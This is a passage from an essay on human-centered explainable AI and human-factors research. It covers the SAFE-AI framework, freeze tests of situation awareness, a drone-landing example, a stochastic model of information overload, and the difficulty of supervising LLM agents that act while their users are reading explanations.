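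They place LIME, along with much other XAI research, at the level of comprehension. Projection can work in two directions. A person may ask what the AI would do if something changed, or what would have to change to produce a desired result.

Sanneman and Shah recommend Endsley's freeze test to check what people know. Experimenters stop a simulation at random moments and ask participants about the current situation. They might ask the rover's engineer how much charge the battery has, how much power the next journey requires, and whether enough will remain for the scientific work. They check the answers against the simulator's records, so the test doesn't depend on whether people feel well informed.

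### What the framework adds to the drone

The drone's operator wants to finish the survey without losing an aircraft, and must decide whether to accept each instruction to abort. Under SAFE-AI, the designer would ask what could change the operator's decision. One answer is the gust speed at which the model would allow a landing.

In the earlier example, the landing score was 0.91 with gusts of 12 metres a second and 0.46 with the usual 4, and any score above 0.5 means abort. If the score rises evenly with gust speed and the other readings stay the same, it reaches 0.5 at roughly 4.7 metres a second. An operator who knows this won't keep the drone waiting for gusts to drop from 12 to 10. LIME's weight of 0.48 for gusts does not show this threshold.

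People in other roles need different information. A technician deciding whether to ground the drone would want a history of its wind readings, which would only distract the operator during a landing.

Sanneman and Shah consider workload both as how much a person must absorb from one message and as how many messages arrive over a longer stretch of work. With four seconds left, the display should probably show only that the drone is aborting and where it will go, and leave the weights until it is safe. If six drones each sent a ten-second explanation every minute, the operator would spend all their time reading.

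To set the right level of trust, the operator needs to know what the system is for, how it works and how well it performs. Trust may also have to differ between functions or conditions. For example, the operator might rely on the landing model in light winds but be suspicious of its scores in gusts stronger than any in its training data.

A freeze test would show whether the operator had taken in this information. The experimenters could stop the simulation and ask the operator which drone had aborted, which reading had mattered most, and whether the drone's next move would cross another's path. They would still have to count safe landings, because Sanneman and Shah regard situation awareness as necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

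SAFE-AI also covers only a person's awareness of the AI. If the wind sensor is stuck, an operator could correctly say what the model did, why it did it and what it will do next, and still accept a needless abort. To catch the fault, the operator needs information about the world that doesn't come through the model, such as another drone's wind reading.

### When more information makes things worse

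Human-factors researchers have also begun to contribute theories specific to XAI. In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) ask why explanations help in some situations and do harm in others. They propose that processing an explanation uses up mental resources and makes people question their own judgement, and that if this goes on too long, people feel they have lost control of the decision and stop engaging with the system.

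They describe this sense of control, which they call autonomy, with an equation from the mathematics of random processes:

dA = μ(I) · A dt + σ · A dW

A is the person's autonomy, which changes over time in two ways. The last term adds random fluctuations of size σ, for example from lapses of attention. The first is a steady trend whose rate, μ, depends on how much information, I, the system provides:

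μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

Without explanations, autonomy grows at the rate μ₀. Information reduces this rate, and each additional unit reduces it by more than the last. At some level of information the rate reaches zero, and beyond that level autonomy declines on average.

With invented values of 0.02 a minute for μ₀ and 0.01 for both β and γ, the trend reaches zero at an information level of 1. At level 2, the trend is −0.04 a minute, and average autonomy falls by about a third in ten minutes.

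People in the model disengage when their autonomy drops below a boundary, which is lower for those with more working memory. If a person starts with twice the autonomy at the boundary and σ is 0.2, the expected time to disengagement is about 12 minutes at level 2 and 35 minutes at level 1. People eventually disengage even at level 1, where average autonomy stays constant, because a run of downward fluctuations can take anyone below the boundary. The safe amount of information therefore depends on the size of the random fluctuations as well as on the trend in average autonomy.

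Margondai and Mouloua tested the theory with computer simulations, in which a system that adjusted its explanations to the user's mental state did better than systems that always explained as much or as little as possible. But their formula for decision quality assumes that quality rises with information at first and then falls, so the simulations show what follows from that assumption without testing whether it is true of people.

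The model also treats information as a single quantity, but earlier experiments suggest that the kind of information a display adds matters as well as the amount. Mercado's fullest display was the most helpful, while in Wright's convoy experiment a single extra fact removed the benefit of an explanation.

They advise limiting the total amount of information and reducing it when the user is overloaded. The limit is sensible and is consistent with SAFE-AI. Adapting continuously to the user is riskier because it may make the system harder to predict, as Klein, Woods and their colleagues had warned. An operator might not know whether a warning had disappeared because the danger was over or because the system had classified the operator as too tired to read it.

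### What crossed over

The human-factors ideas that reached human-centered XAI most clearly are those that researchers can turn into a measure or a list of requirements.

| Idea from human factors | How far it reached human-centered XAI |
|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | Widely: it appears in the interviews with IBM's designers, the psychologists' measures and SAFE-AI |
| Workload | Fairly widely, mainly as a measure in user studies |
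| Situation awareness | Clearly in SAFE-AI, but it plays no central part in the HCI frameworks described here |
| Analysis of the user's work | Partly: SAFE-AI requires it, and the psychologists recommend it |
| Observability during operation | Partly: SAFE-AI includes what the AI is doing now, but much XAI research still explains finished outputs |
| Supervisory control | Little: none of these frameworks takes it as its basis |

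Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on how people use explanations in systems such as search engines. They list the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire that human-factors researchers published in 1988, among the tools commonly used to evaluate explanations. Researchers can add it to almost any experiment without changing what the system does, whereas making a system observable may require a different interface or even a different machine.

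Zhang and colleagues also report that static explanations are still more common than interactive ones. They chose databases that cover fields such as HCI and information science, which they considered most relevant to human-centered explainability. Human-factors research may therefore be less visible in their survey than in XAI as a whole.

Explainable AI and human-factors research also describe users differently. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies, adapts its design goals to two groups, AI novices and data experts. A drone operator with twenty years' experience but no training in machine learning would presumably count as a novice. Human-factors researchers would first ask what the operator is responsible for, how much time they have and what else needs their attention.

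The psychologists came closer to this view. Mueller and colleagues consider it impractical to develop a useful explanation system away from the work it is meant to support. They also point out that people at work use several systems at once and have to combine the information themselves. Roth saw something similar among technicians who used an expert system.

Even SAFE-AI came from outside the usual human-factors channels. Sanneman and Shah worked in MIT's aeronautics department and published it in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction*, which probably helped it reach XAI researchers who read HCI journals. But in 2025 Nobles was still making the general case for using human factors in XAI, in *Human Factors Engineering in Explainable AI*. That would hardly have been necessary if XAI researchers already used human factors routinely.

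### Supervising agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model can plan a series of steps and carry them out with other software. If a person asks it to tidy up a company's customer records, it might search the database, then write and run a program to merge duplicates. The agent may have deleted the wrong records by the time the person reads an explanation of the result.

The sixth CHI workshop on human-centered XAI, on the CHI 2026 programme, was devoted to AI agents that plan, use tools and coordinate with other systems. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, the organisers write that current XAI approaches fail to deal with these agents and that their own frameworks struggle too. They want users to understand the chain of actions an agent could set off, the risks involved and why it is taking so long to respond.

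The organisers present this as a fundamental challenge to XAI, and it is one for methods designed to explain a single output. But the needs they describe resemble the questions pilots asked in the 1990s. A user who wonders why an agent has gone quiet is in a similar position to the crew in Norman's fuel-leak example.

Other papers explicitly return to the older work, including *The Work Behind Delegation* and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which both use Sheridan's framework. Research on agents therefore includes some direct use of human factors and some apparent rediscovery of it, but a workshop description and two papers are too few to show which is more common.

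AI agents may bring XAI and human-factors science closer together than earlier XAI did, because they remove one reason for the separation. XAI researchers could ignore human supervision while they were explaining individual classifications, but that is much harder when the system keeps acting while the user reads the explanation.

### Frameworks that nobody has compared

Human-centered researchers arguably don't meet their own standard. They criticize other XAI researchers for not testing explanations on people, but they seldom test whether their own frameworks lead to better explanations. Liao and colleagues interviewed designers, Wang and colleagues ran a design exercise, and Sanneman and Shah worked through an invented example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers validate most frameworks by debating them or seeing whether they last.

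Defenders can reply that a framework is a guide to designing and testing a system, so the system needs testing rather than the framework. Some of the components also have supporting evidence. Researchers have used Endsley's freeze test in many fields, and experiments on agent transparency found that people understood and predicted an agent better when they saw more of its reasoning and expectations.

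This answers only part of the objection. A reliable test of situation awareness can show that a display has failed, but not that designers who follow SAFE-AI will produce a better display than those who rely on the question bank or on common sense. A framework with good components can also be unhelpful if it takes too long to apply or leads designers to show too much.

A direct comparison would be expensive but possible. Several design teams could receive the same landing model, with some using SAFE-AI, some the question bank and some neither. Trained operators would then use each team's display to supervise simulated drone flights, a few of them with a stuck wind sensor. Each group would need several teams so that one talented designer couldn't decide the result.
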